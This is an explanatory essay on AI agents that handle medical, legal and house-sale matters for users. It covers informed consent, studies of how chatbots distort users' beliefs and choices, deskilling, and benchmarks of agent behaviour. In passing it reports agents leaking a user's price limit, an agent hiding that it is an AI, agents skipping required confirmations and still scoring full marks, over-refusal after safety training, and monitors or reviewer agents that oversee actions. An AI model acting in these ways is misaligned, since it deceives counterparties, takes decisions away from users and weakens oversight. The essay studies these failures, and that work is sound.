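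Suppose a 66-year-old man with this diagnosis asks his agent to deal with it. The agent reads his records, recommends surgery and books it. He *understands his options* if he can name the other two treatments and say what harm each might do him. He is *choosing by his own values* if a change in his priorities would change the choice. He might want surgery if he can't bear to live with an untreated tumour, or prefer to wait if he is more afraid of incontinence. He can *refuse or reverse* the decision while he can still cancel the booking, but not once the surgeon has begun. He *keeps the skill to decide next time* if he could weigh a new test result without the agent.

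One part can be missing when the others are present. The man might understand all three treatments and be free to cancel, yet want the operation only because the agent told him that most men his age would want it.

### What informed consent can and can't offer

Medicine has long let people hand over a dangerous task while staying in charge of it. Its main rule is *informed consent*. The doctor explains the treatment, its risks and the alternatives. The patient must be mentally able to decide, understand the explanation, and agree without pressure.

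A British case shows how much the doctor has to explain. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby. Her doctor didn't mention the 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck, because she thought most women who heard of it would ask for a caesarean. The baby did get stuck and suffered severe injuries. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ruled for Montgomery and held that doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant. By that standard, the man's agent would have to tell him about monitoring even if it predicted that he would choose monitoring over the surgery it recommends.

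Informed consent is also hard to apply to agents because of timing and scope. A patient agrees to a particular operation shortly before it happens, but someone who connects a mailbox to an agent in June agrees to whatever it may do with letters that haven't arrived yet, such as a settlement offer that comes in October. No hospital would accept a consent form that allowed any operation the staff thought useful over the coming year. The agent could ask for approval at each step, but a user who has to answer 40 requests a day will soon stop reading them.

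The explanation is also less independent of the recommendation than it looks, because the same model usually produces both, so a mistake in one is likely to appear in the other. Patients consent to what happens to their own bodies, but an agent's work often affects someone who has agreed to nothing, such as a brother who doesn't know he is arguing with software.

Consent to delegate a decision also doesn't cover the effect on a person's ability to make the next one. Doctors have never had to consider this kind of effect when asking for consent to surgery, because nobody expects patients to learn to operate.

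### What real conversations show

The largest study of how AI affects people's control, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), covers about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for three ways a conversation could reduce a user's control. The user might come to believe something false (*reality distortion*), adopt a judgement that isn't their own (*value judgment distortion*), or act against their own values (*action distortion*).

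A model first filtered out conversations where this question is rarely relevant, such as most coding help. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For example, if a user with vague symptoms fears a rare disease, a reply that mentions more common causes and suggests seeing a doctor rates "none", while one that confirms the disease rates "severe". A reply could distort a value judgement by calling a user's partner "toxic", or distort an action by providing a message to an ex that the user sends unchanged.

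Anthropic gives these approximate rates for all conversations:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Handing over actions was the most common pattern at the moderate level, with many people letting the chatbot make a few important decisions. It was the rarest pattern at the severe level, with very few people letting the chatbot run their lives.

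The rates were much higher in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, according to the paper, though the figure in Anthropic's chart is closer to 9.5%. The rate was about 5% for health, 3% for legal and government matters, and just over 1% for business and finance. It was close to zero for software development, the most common topic.

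These are rates of *potential* harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had done something they regretted or that went against their values in 0.018%. Some people who had sent a message drafted by Claude later told it things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot.

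Users mostly asked Claude to decide or write for them, with requests like "what should I do" or "write this for me", and accepted the result with little objection. Anthropic describes people "voluntarily ceding" control and Claude going along with it. This is a different problem from a chatbot manipulating people, and it is harder to fix by making the model more honest.

The study has weaknesses. Anthropic used its own model to study its own product, although the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. The researchers saw only single conversations, not what happened afterwards. The action scale also partly measures how much people delegate, so someone who sensibly left a whole insurance appeal to Claude could get a worse rating than someone who gave up and paid. Nobody has rated a million conversations with friends, brokers or lawyers in the same way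 for comparison, and a sister who tells someone that her partner is a narcissist and she must leave him would also get a bad rating.

The figures also come from a chatbot, where users usually have to copy a message and send it themselves. This gives them a last chance to reconsider, which an agent with access to their email can remove.

### Does relying on AI wear away judgement?

Single conversations can't show whether people become less able to decide over time. Experiments on skill offer some indirect evidence. Turkish students who practised school mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did worse in an exam afterwards, and adults show a similar effect after only a few minutes.

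Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave American adults a series of fraction problems. Some had a chatbot already loaded with the answers. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People in the chatbot group solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while those in the other group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

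Part of that gap came from a design flaw. The researchers had excluded people who did badly during practice, but weak solvers with a chatbot didn't do badly, so they stayed in. A second experiment excluded people based on a test taken beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, with no significant difference in skipping. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% against 89%.

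How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who said they mostly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had a chatbot. Participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but they had scored about the same on the test beforehand.

Liu and colleagues tested participants immediately, so the effect might fade within the hour. The participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, and a person with a home at stake would try harder. The tendency to give up still matters for people who use agents, because checking an agent's work often means reading a dull 30-page document to the end.

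Checking facts with an AI can have a similar drawback. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people who discussed news stories with an AI increasingly relied on its verdicts and became worse at spotting fake stories on their own, though they remained as good as before at recognising real ones.

People who delegate to agents may also stop asking other people for advice. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. Over five days they became more willing to take its advice. By the end they were more comfortable asking a chatbot than asking a friend or an expert, and in two of the three groups they had become less comfortable asking people. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so it can't rule out that a week of thinking about relationships caused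 these changes. But if the effect is real, users would be less likely to get the second opinion that could catch an agent's mistake.

Professionals who give second opinions might lose skill as well. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can highlight possible growths on the screen. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors in Poland found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before their clinics introduced such software and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared only two three-month periods, so a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

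A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used the software. The experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The less experienced doctors did better while using the software but showed no clear benefit afterward. The trial can't rule out a small loss, and it counted growths differently from the Polish study, but together the two studies make a large and general decline look unlikely.

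Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill matters for autonomy when people need it to see their situation accurately, to know what they value or to act on those values. They point out that people who rely on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars are no less in control of their lives. Few people need to know how to sell a house, but a seller must be able to tell whether the advice they get is good.

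### The journalist who sold his house

Stuart A. Thompson, a technology journalist at the New York Times, noticed himself losing control over his own decisions when he used Google's Gemini to sell his family's house in upstate New York in spring 2026. He described the sale in an essay that the paper published on 28 May. The Star also carries the essay, under the title *I tried to sell my house with a chatbot*.

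Thompson asked hundreds of questions over three weeks. When brokers wrote to him, he pasted their messages into the chatbot and pasted its replies back. Within days he found it "almost impossible" to make a decision without the chatbot's opinion. He had thought he was improving his own skills, but FlowingData quotes him as concluding that "in reality, I was replacing them".

By most measures the sale went well. He accepted an offer of about $605,000 and estimates that using AI gained him more than $90,000. About $36,000 of that is fees he didn't pay. The rest is how much the offer exceeded his asking price, which is doubtful to credit to the chatbot because the asking price was a guess. When he worried that he had set it too low, the chatbot reassured him that he had stumbled on an "accidental strategy".

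It also made a serious mistake when it told Thompson to state in the listing that he would pay the buyer's broker nothing. The rules forbid this, and he could have been fined. He knew this only because his listing service had warned him.

But Thompson kept more control than his conclusion suggests. He and his wife agreed on the offer that seemed most certain, although another was slightly higher. Thompson himself thought of asking the buyers to pay their own broker's 2% commission, which saved him more than $12,000. He would have felt awkward raising this with a broker of his own, whose living depends on commissions, but he didn't have to be as polite with the software.

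### Is an agent like a lawyer or a broker?

A broker would also have made many of Thompson's decisions for him. People have long handed difficult matters to professionals, and few would say a patient loses her autonomy by letting a surgeon operate. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in 1988 that autonomy is the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or change them. On that view, a person can leave many decisions to others and stay autonomous, provided she still endorses the arrangement when she thinks about it.

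The argument is even stronger for people who can't afford a professional. For the woman with the hospital bill, an agent that writes the appeal gives her a realistic alternative to paying. She gains control even if she writes none of the letter, as long as she knows what's in it and can decide not to send it.

The comparison with professionals depends on what makes them safe to rely on, and part of that is their licence. Few clients could judge a lawyer's work themselves, so they rely partly on the licence. An agent has no licence to lose, and a user who can't judge its advice has little to go on apart from the company's reputation.

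An agent may have more facts about its user than any professional does. It may have ten years of email, while a lawyer in a first meeting has half an hour and a folder of documents. But having those facts is different from knowing the user's priorities. A good lawyer asks clients what they want from the case and notices when they hesitate, whereas models seldom request missing information.

Professionals don't always put the client first, even where the law requires it. If a house sells for $10,000 more, a broker on a 3% commission earns an extra $300, which is little reward for another two weeks of viewings. In a 2008 study of nearly 100,000 home sales around Chicago, the economists Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson found that brokers left their own homes on the market about ten days longer than their clients' homes and sold them for nearly 4% more. An AI agent doesn't get tired of viewings,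 so it could do better here. But the company behind the agent may earn money from one of the options without the user ever learning about it, whereas a broker's commission is written into the contract.

A professional can also refuse to help. Dela Torre's lawyer told her that her case was over, and a chatbot allegedly helped her to reopen it anyway. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that teachers know when not to help, whereas current AI systems rarely refuse unless safety is at stake. But refusals can also reduce a person's control, as when a doctor won't discuss an option or a lawyer turns away a poor client with a good claim. An agent that disagrees with a user would serve her best by saying so clearly, explaining why, and then leaving the decision to her.

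The biggest difference between AI agents and human advisers is probably scale. Suppose 1,000 tenants each ask a different lawyer about a new deadline, and each lawyer has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. About 50 tenants will receive a wrong date. If all 1,000 instead rely on one model with the same 5% chance of misreading the rule, there is a 5% chance that they all receive a wrong date. Real models give varying answers to differently worded questions, so the contrast would be less stark in practice. Still, a tenant who checks the date with her neighbour's agent may be asking the same model again, which is a weaker check than asking a second lawyer. However, the company that runs the model can correct the mistake for everyone at once.

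When many people use the same agent, its values spread as widely as its errors. A broker who likes quick sales will lead a few dozen families a year to sell quickly, but a widely used agent that favors quick sales could change how a whole city sells its homes, even though every seller would feel that the choice was theirs.

### When an agent learns what its user likes

An agent that remembers its user's choices should get better at following her values, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that this could reduce the risk of distortion. But such an agent can also narrow her options.

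Suppose a buyer likes town and country homes equally and saves one in five of either kind. By chance, three of the first four homes he saves are in the country. The agent infers that he prefers the country, so it next shows him 30 country homes and 10 town homes. He saves a fifth of each, which makes six country homes and two town homes. Three quarters of his choices are again in the country, so the agent's guess looks right, but only because it showed him three times as many country homes.

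A better-designed agent would compare how often he saves each kind of home when he sees it, and would find no difference. It would also keep showing him a few homes that don't fit the pattern. Otherwise it may stop showing him town homes, and then he could never correct the mistake by saving one.

After six months of looking at country homes, he might also come to prefer them. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier research which found that recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products, can shape people's preferences as well as adapt to them. In their own experiment, one version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations and another knew the user's answers to a long questionnaire. Neither made people feel closer to it or accept more impossible suggestions than a version that knew nothing about them. This is mildly reassuring, but the experiment lasted only five days,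 and the chatbot gave advice without deciding which homes or treatments people would hear about.

Old preferences can also be a problem for agents, as they are for a model trained on a patient's old emails. If an agent filters a 75-year-old woman's treatment options by what she told it at 60, she may not find out that there is anything to reconsider.

### Why a satisfied user proves little

Companies often judge their products by whether users like them, which can be misleading on this question. Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but users who had adopted a false belief and seemed to act on it remained pleased with the conversation.

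That makes sense, because a person who believes something false doesn't know it's false. Similarly, the buyer can't regret losing out on a town house he never saw, and the man with prostate cancer may be grateful for an operation he wouldn't have chosen had he known about monitoring. People also adjust to what they get. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

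The same is true of human advisers. In 2012 Jane Weeks and colleagues published a survey of 1,193 American patients who were having chemotherapy for advanced lung or bowel cancer. The chemotherapy could prolong their lives but was very unlikely to cure them, and 69% of those with lung cancer and 81% of those with bowel cancer did not seem to understand this. Patients who gave their doctor the highest marks for communication were more likely to be mistaken.

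A user's unhappiness is also weak evidence, since honest advice about a weak lawsuit or a bad scan is unpleasant to hear. Tests such as HumanAgencyBench can score whether a model's replies support people's control, but they don't measure what a particular user understood. A more revealing test would be to tell the man about the treatment his agent left out, while he can still cancel the surgery, and ask whether he would have wanted to know about it.

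## How can such agents be tested?

One way to test a medical agent is to tell a patient about a treatment it left out and ask whether he would have wanted to know. This requires a real patient who is facing an operation. Testers usually replace the patient with a substitute, such as an exam question, a written conversation or a second language model that plays him. These substitutes make a test cheaper, quicker and easier to repeat, but each removes part of what makes these matters difficult.

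### Exam questions

In the simplest tests, a model gets a multiple-choice question and a program compares its answer with the key. MedQA, the best-known medical set, uses questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In September 2026 a model from the medical AI company OpenEvidence became the first to get a perfect score, according to *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026).

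If the best models all get perfect scores on a test, it can't show which of them is better. High scores may also partly reflect memorization, since exam questions often end up in the text that models learn from. The model with the best exam result isn't always the best at answering people. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes a study in which Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.2 on the MedQA exam, by 97.4% to 94.2%. On 500 items from HealthBench, a test based on conversations, GPT-5.2 scored 88 out of 100 and Gemini scored 79.3.

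Exams mainly fail to test the work of picking out the relevant facts, because whoever wrote the question has already done it. The British experiment with medical scenarios showed how much goes wrong when ordinary people have to do this themselves. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* argues that the leading legal benchmarks therefore can't support conclusions about access to justice. They measure how well a model can do with good input, and the gap between that and what a person without a lawyer gets from the model may even widen as models improve.

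### Conversations graded by experts' criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is closer to what users do. It has 5,000 conversations in 49 languages, and the model must write the next reply in each. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries. For each conversation, physicians wrote a *rubric*, a checklist of what a good reply should and shouldn't contain. TechRound reports a total of 48,562 criteria, each worth up to 10 points or carrying a penalty.

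The score for a reply is the points it earned divided by the most it could have earned. Suppose a user writes that her father, who takes blood thinners, hit his head an hour ago and feels fine. A rubric might give 10 points for sending him to an emergency department, 5 for explaining the risk of bleeding and 5 for listing warning signs, and subtract 8 for saying that he can wait until tomorrow. A reply that explains the risk and lists the signs but says he can wait gets (5 + 5 − 8) / 20, or 10%.

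Physicians can't grade every reply from every new model, so OpenAI uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to decide whether each reply meets each criterion. OpenAI compared these decisions with physicians' own. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), the model agreed with physicians in 55% to 75% of cases, about as often as physicians agreed with each other. The grader is therefore roughly as good as another doctor, but doctors differ a lot about what makes a good reply.

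In April 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians. It consists of 525 cases chosen from 15,079 conversations, some of them deliberate attempts to trip up the model. The newer GPT-5.4 grades the replies, and long ones lose points. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the launch scores: 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, 48.1 for plain GPT-5.4, 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7, 43.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 43.7 for physicians, who had unlimited time and web access. A correct but brief reply can miss many criteria, so the physicians' score doesn't mean they were wrong more than half the time.

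A month later, *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) reported a score of 62.7 for a system that passes each case through several specialised steps. Cruz and Rey-Blanco work for the company that sells the underlying platform, and the system's lead over ChatGPT for Clinicians is within the margin of error. They also found that the standard test software gives the model only the user's last message, although 22% of the cases include a follow-up question. Supplying the whole conversation, without changing the system, raised an earlier version's score by about 5 or 6 points, depending on the grader. That is more than the gap between most of the models on OpenAI's list.

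Rubric tests miss mistakes that nobody predicted, so a reply can meet every criterion and still contain an invented drug interaction. Most of these tests also grade only text. *MoveBench* (2026) points out that health benchmarks mostly treat models as sources of information rather than as agents that act. One exception is PhysicianBench, described in *InclusionMed* (2026), though its agents work for a doctor rather than a patient. They retrieve records and carry out instructions in a simulated hospital system, and an attempt succeeds only if both the actions and the written reasoning pass.

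*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes that tests of public legal tools check for mistakes laypeople are likely to make, such as filing in the wrong court, missing a deadline or relying on another state's law. LexPilot and DLawBench partly do this by starting from a client's incomplete story.

Several new tests deal with painful conversations. *AttuneBench* (2026) uses 200 real conversations between people and models, with notes on how each person's mood changed and which replies they would have preferred. *HEART* (2026) takes 300 exchanges on topics such as grief and family conflict, has both people and models write the next supportive reply, and compares the replies without revealing who wrote them. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) focuses on high-risk mental health conversations. In all three, the model talks to the person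 who needs support. None of them tests whether a model can help someone deal with another person's feelings, as when a sister has to tell her brother about a care home.

### HumanAgencyBench

A reply can be accurate and kind and still take a decision away from the user. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models for six behaviours that should help people stay in control. GPT-4.1 wrote thousands of user messages, and the researchers kept 500 varied ones for each behaviour. Another OpenAI model, o3, graded the replies. Each reply started with 10 points and lost points for each fault, such as 7 for giving a student an answer they had asked to work out alone.

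| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value above money or another common benefit | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
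| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the model to be a partner, financial adviser or similar | 33.0% |

No developer did well on everything. Anthropic's models were the best overall and the most likely to leave big decisions to the user, at 59.5% compared with 17.8% for xAI's. But they scored only 25.1% on avoiding value manipulation, the lowest of any developer. For example, a home seller might prefer a lower offer from a buyer who promises to keep the orchard, and such a model might push her toward a higher one.

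Newer models did better in some areas and worse in others. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 asked for missing information far more often than most older models, scoring 62% to 81%. On social boundaries, the scores of Claude models fell from around 90% in the 3.5 generation to between 12% and 24% in the next.

Sturgeon and colleagues don't want developers to treat the scores as a ranking or a target, because people disagree about what supports a person's control. They had 468 people grade some of the same replies, and these graders agreed with one another less than o3 agreed with their average. Each test is also a single English message written by a model, so an agent that handles a dispute for three months could gradually take over without ever failing one.

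### When a model is the judge

Many of these tests rely on one language model to grade another, which is a problem if both make the same mistakes. In 2025 California extended the time a tenant has to answer an eviction lawsuit from five court days to ten. A model trained mostly on older text might tell a tenant on the seventh court day that she is too late, and a grader trained on the same text might mark that answer correct.

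*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern when models graded answers whose correctness was already known. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. The effect was larger for models from the same company or family as the judge.

How much the judge overstates the agent's accuracy depends on how many mistakes the two models share. Suppose the agent gets 10% of its answers wrong. If the judge misses a fifth of those errors and makes no other mistakes, the measured accuracy will be 92%. If it misses four fifths of them because it makes the same mistakes as the agent, the measured accuracy will be 98%.

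Judges can also favour a familiar style. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models from their own families, and that some judges favoured their own answers by about as much as the score difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. OpenAI created HealthBench, supplies the model that grades it and sells products that it ranks. These ties don't make the results wrong, and bias can favour either company's models: Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system, which runs on Gemini models, a somewhat higher score than OpenAI's grader did.

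Using several judges from different companies helps, but they may disagree. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserted errors into answers to HealthBench questions and had three strong models from different families grade the results. All three agreed on about 38% of the pairs they compared. On 53.6%, two agreed and the third differed, and on 8.8% each reached a different verdict. For a deadline or a drug dose, it is safer to have a person check a sample of the grades against the actual rule.

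### τ-bench and the measure pass^k

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent can complete a task while somebody keeps talking to it, which none of the tests described so far does. Agents do customer service for a shop and an airline, using a database, tools for changing it and a list of company rules. A second language model plays the customer and follows a hidden script. In one script, the customer wants to return a water bottle, is in debt and sad, and writes very briefly. At the end, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct outcome and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information.

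Yao and colleagues also introduced *pass^k* to measure how consistent agents are. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits programmers because they can discard failed attempts, which people selling a house can't do.

If an agent succeeds 95% of the time and its failures are independent, its chance of succeeding 20 times in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. It has the same chance of handling a hospital bill without anything going badly wrong, if the bill takes 20 letters and phone calls and each carries an independent 5% risk.

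To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times, count the c successes, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. With 6 successes in 8 attempts, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 54%. Pass@2 is 96%, because 27 of the 28 pairs contain at least one success.

In 2024 GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The real figure was higher because GPT-4o almost always completed some tasks and almost always failed others. A developer can find and block the kinds of case that an agent consistently fails, but random failures can affect any user.

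τ-bench has an important gap for matters like these. Its rules may require the customer to confirm a return before the agent processes it, but the program doesn't check whether the customer did. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can skip the confirmation and still get full marks. The tasks are also mostly about parcels and flights. A later extension called τ-trait, which *CAST* (2026) describes, gives the simulated users different personalities and adds 20 telehealth tasks.

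### Agents that bargain and keep secrets

In τ-bench the agent works for the company. In newer tests it works for the user and deals with a simulated counterparty. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) scores a buyer's agent by how far below the buyer's limit it gets the price, and counts a deal above the limit as worse than no deal. This is stricter than counting deals, but like the earlier bargaining experiments it measures only price.

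PrincipalBench, the test in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), checks whether an agent stays loyal under pressure. In one case, an agent selling a Honda Civic for $15,000 must not reveal that the owner would take $12,000, and the simulated buyer immediately asks for the lowest price. According to *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), instructions and extra training made models leak less in such tests but also refuse more things they should have done.

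An agent can also give away a limit without stating it. If it lowers its price from $15,000 to $13,000, then $12,300, then $12,050, the buyer can guess that the lowest acceptable price is $12,000. SovereignNegotiation-Bench tests whether agents stay within the authority their user gave them. It checks messages and documents for secrets, but not the pattern of offers.

*PrivacyBench* (2025) tests privacy by counting two opposite mistakes: telling a secret to the wrong person and hiding it from someone the user trusts. Both matter in the care home case, where the brother shouldn't learn about his mother's fall from an agent but does need to know that she left the gas on. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer containing made-up personal data. The researchers warn against reading their leak rates as estimates of real harm, because they deliberately chose difficult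 situations. *MyPCBench* (2026) avoids the issue of leaks by giving its agents the computer of Michael Scott, the boss in the sitcom *The Office*, whose files contain little sensitive information.

### Why simulated users mislead

All these tests assume that a language model can stand in for a person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked this by having 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks. They compared these people with 31 models playing the same role, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers and did better with most general-purpose models, succeeding in up to 77.8%.

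Simulated customers are easier to deal with than real ones. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. Models tended to give their name, email address and order number straight away, whereas a real customer might just say she needs help with a return. The models also complained less when something went wrong. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people, and in a small trial, instructions to behave more like real customers made the overall match worse.

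Models that judged the conversations also rated the agent's manner more favourably than people did. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's own scoring program marked as failures, and they were not fully satisfied with a third of those it marked as successes. Neither measure is clearly right, since the program rejects some reasonable solutions and a satisfied customer may not notice that her refund went to the wrong card.

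The results also depend on which model simulates the user and which people it replaces. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the simulating model moved an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Simulated users were a particularly poor substitute for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Checking the simulators doesn't catch every problem. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that when researchers made a simulated user give one agent better feedback than it deserved, the agents' ranking changed, and three sets of checks did not detect the problem.

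The people in Zhou's study were also acting, and they only had to pretend they wanted to change a flight. A model playing a man with a new cancer diagnosis will probably ask sensible questions and give full answers, but a real patient may leave out the symptom that scares him most.

### Trials with real people

A randomised trial gives some people the agent and others their usual alternatives, then compares what happens to them. It can measure outcomes such as whether tenants keep their homes. It also shows whether the agent is better than a search engine or no help, which a benchmark score cannot show.

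Such trials are slow, and the company would probably have replaced the model by the time the cases ended. They also need many people. Suppose a third of tenants keep their homes without the agent and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of ten percentage points. They would need about 370 tenants in each group. If only half of those offered the agent used it, the average improvement would shrink to five points and each group would need more than 1,400 tenants.

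Even a large trial can miss rare but serious harms. If none of 370 users suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.8%, or one in 125. Researchers also can't ethically give someone an agent they expect to do worse than the help that person already has. Trials are therefore best suited to people who would otherwise have no help, or to tasks such as insurance appeals where a professional can check the letter before it goes out.

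### Monitoring after release

Once a product has millions of users, its developer can look for rare failures in real conversations. OpenAI says more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health or wellness every week. If 0.1% of them got a dangerous answer, that would be more than 230,000 people a week.

OpenAI runs automatic monitors on these conversations. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* reports that the share of health answers flagged for a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. That could be a fall from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%, so the figure doesn't show how often answers are still flagged. No outside group has verified it. If the monitor is a language model, it may miss the same mistakes as the model it checks.

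Monitoring shows what an agent wrote but rarely what happened next. Companies don't hear from users who later miss a court deadline or die, and someone who sold a house too cheaply may never find out. The counterparty usually has no way to report a problem. Companies could learn more by asking consenting users a few months later how the matter ended, and by giving counterparties an address for complaints. The results would be more credible if outside researchers could study them, though medical and legal conversations are too private to share freely.

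### What a full test would measure

No existing test follows one real case from the first question to the final outcome for everyone involved. A full test would need to measure at least four things.

One measure is whether *the user understood the stakes afterwards*. Testers could ask the man who is suing his former partner how likely he is to win, what continuing will cost him and whether he can reopen the case after settling, then compare his answers with the file and an independent lawyer's estimate. HealthBench grades the explanation but not what anyone learned from it. The British medical experiment came closer because it checked which course of action people chose, but its participants were healthy volunteers with invented symptoms.

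The test should also show whether *the outcome fitted the user's own goals*. A home seller could write down her priorities before the agent sees them, such as that she must move by August and would accept $10,000 less to do so. Researchers would later compare the sale with what she wrote, and ask her whether her priorities had changed and why. HumanAgencyBench checks whether a model respects unusual values, but only in its reply to one message. The bargaining tests give the agent a goal without checking whether it is the right one.

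Existing tests are weakest at measuring *what happened to the counterparty*. Testers could ask the buyer, landlord or brother whether the agent told them anything false, pressured them, or revealed something they shouldn't have learned. Anthropic asked people in its office market how fair their deals were, and the privacy tests catch some leaks. But in PrincipalBench's Honda case, the agent is told not to mention that it is an AI, so it could obey and pass while the buyer believes he is talking to a person.

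The last measure, whether *the agent stopped when it should*, has the best coverage. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) puts agents on simulated platforms designed to get the user's data or money, and checks whether they ask the user when they must, and only then. Of the 17 open models tested, those that followed users' wishes most faithfully also interrupted them least. Adding a checklist or a filter closed only a small part of the gap between the models and a simple program that follows fixed rules. The users and their secrets were invented, so a test for medical, property and legal matters would still need harder cases, such as a settlement offer that expires tonight or a message from a brother who may be thinking of suicide.

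## What controls keep the user in charge while an agent works?

An agent that stops at the right moment in 99 out of 100 tests will still sometimes go ahead when it shouldn't, and the user then depends on the product's controls. OpenAI's dots combine most of the controls consumer agents now offer.

### The controls in dots

The strictest limit applies when the user hasn't asked for anything. A dot can then look through connected apps for useful news, which OpenAI calls proactive research. In this mode it can read and save private notes, but its research tools can't send messages, change content in connected apps or operate a browser, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. Neither the user nor the dot can switch this limit off. For the woman with the $4,800 hospital bill, a dot could notice overnight that her insurer had written, but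 it couldn't reply.

Once a user gives the dot a task, OpenAI's built-in rules determine what it may do alone and what needs the user's approval. The user can make these rules stricter or looser in the Custom Rules settings. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* recommends telling the dot never to send a message until the user has approved the exact wording and recipients. The dot shouldn't treat approval of one message as permission to send the next, or a budget as permission to buy.

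OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes another layer, "a separate check before dots act". In a similar check in Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers, a second AI agent reviews actions that go beyond Codex's standing permissions. In one comparison, OpenAI counted 720 actions that would have interrupted users under manual approval. The reviewing agent allowed 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

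OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that this check can make mistakes and reviews only an agent's requests to cross a boundary. A similar check in a dot would not catch a settlement offer that the dot overlooked, because the dot would have taken no action.

OpenAI says the AI model never sees the password when a dot signs in to a website through the password manager 1Password. But Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) points out that the user approves the login once and the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. If the woman approves a login to her insurance account on Monday so that the dot can download a statement, the dot may still have access to the account when it starts another task on Tuesday.

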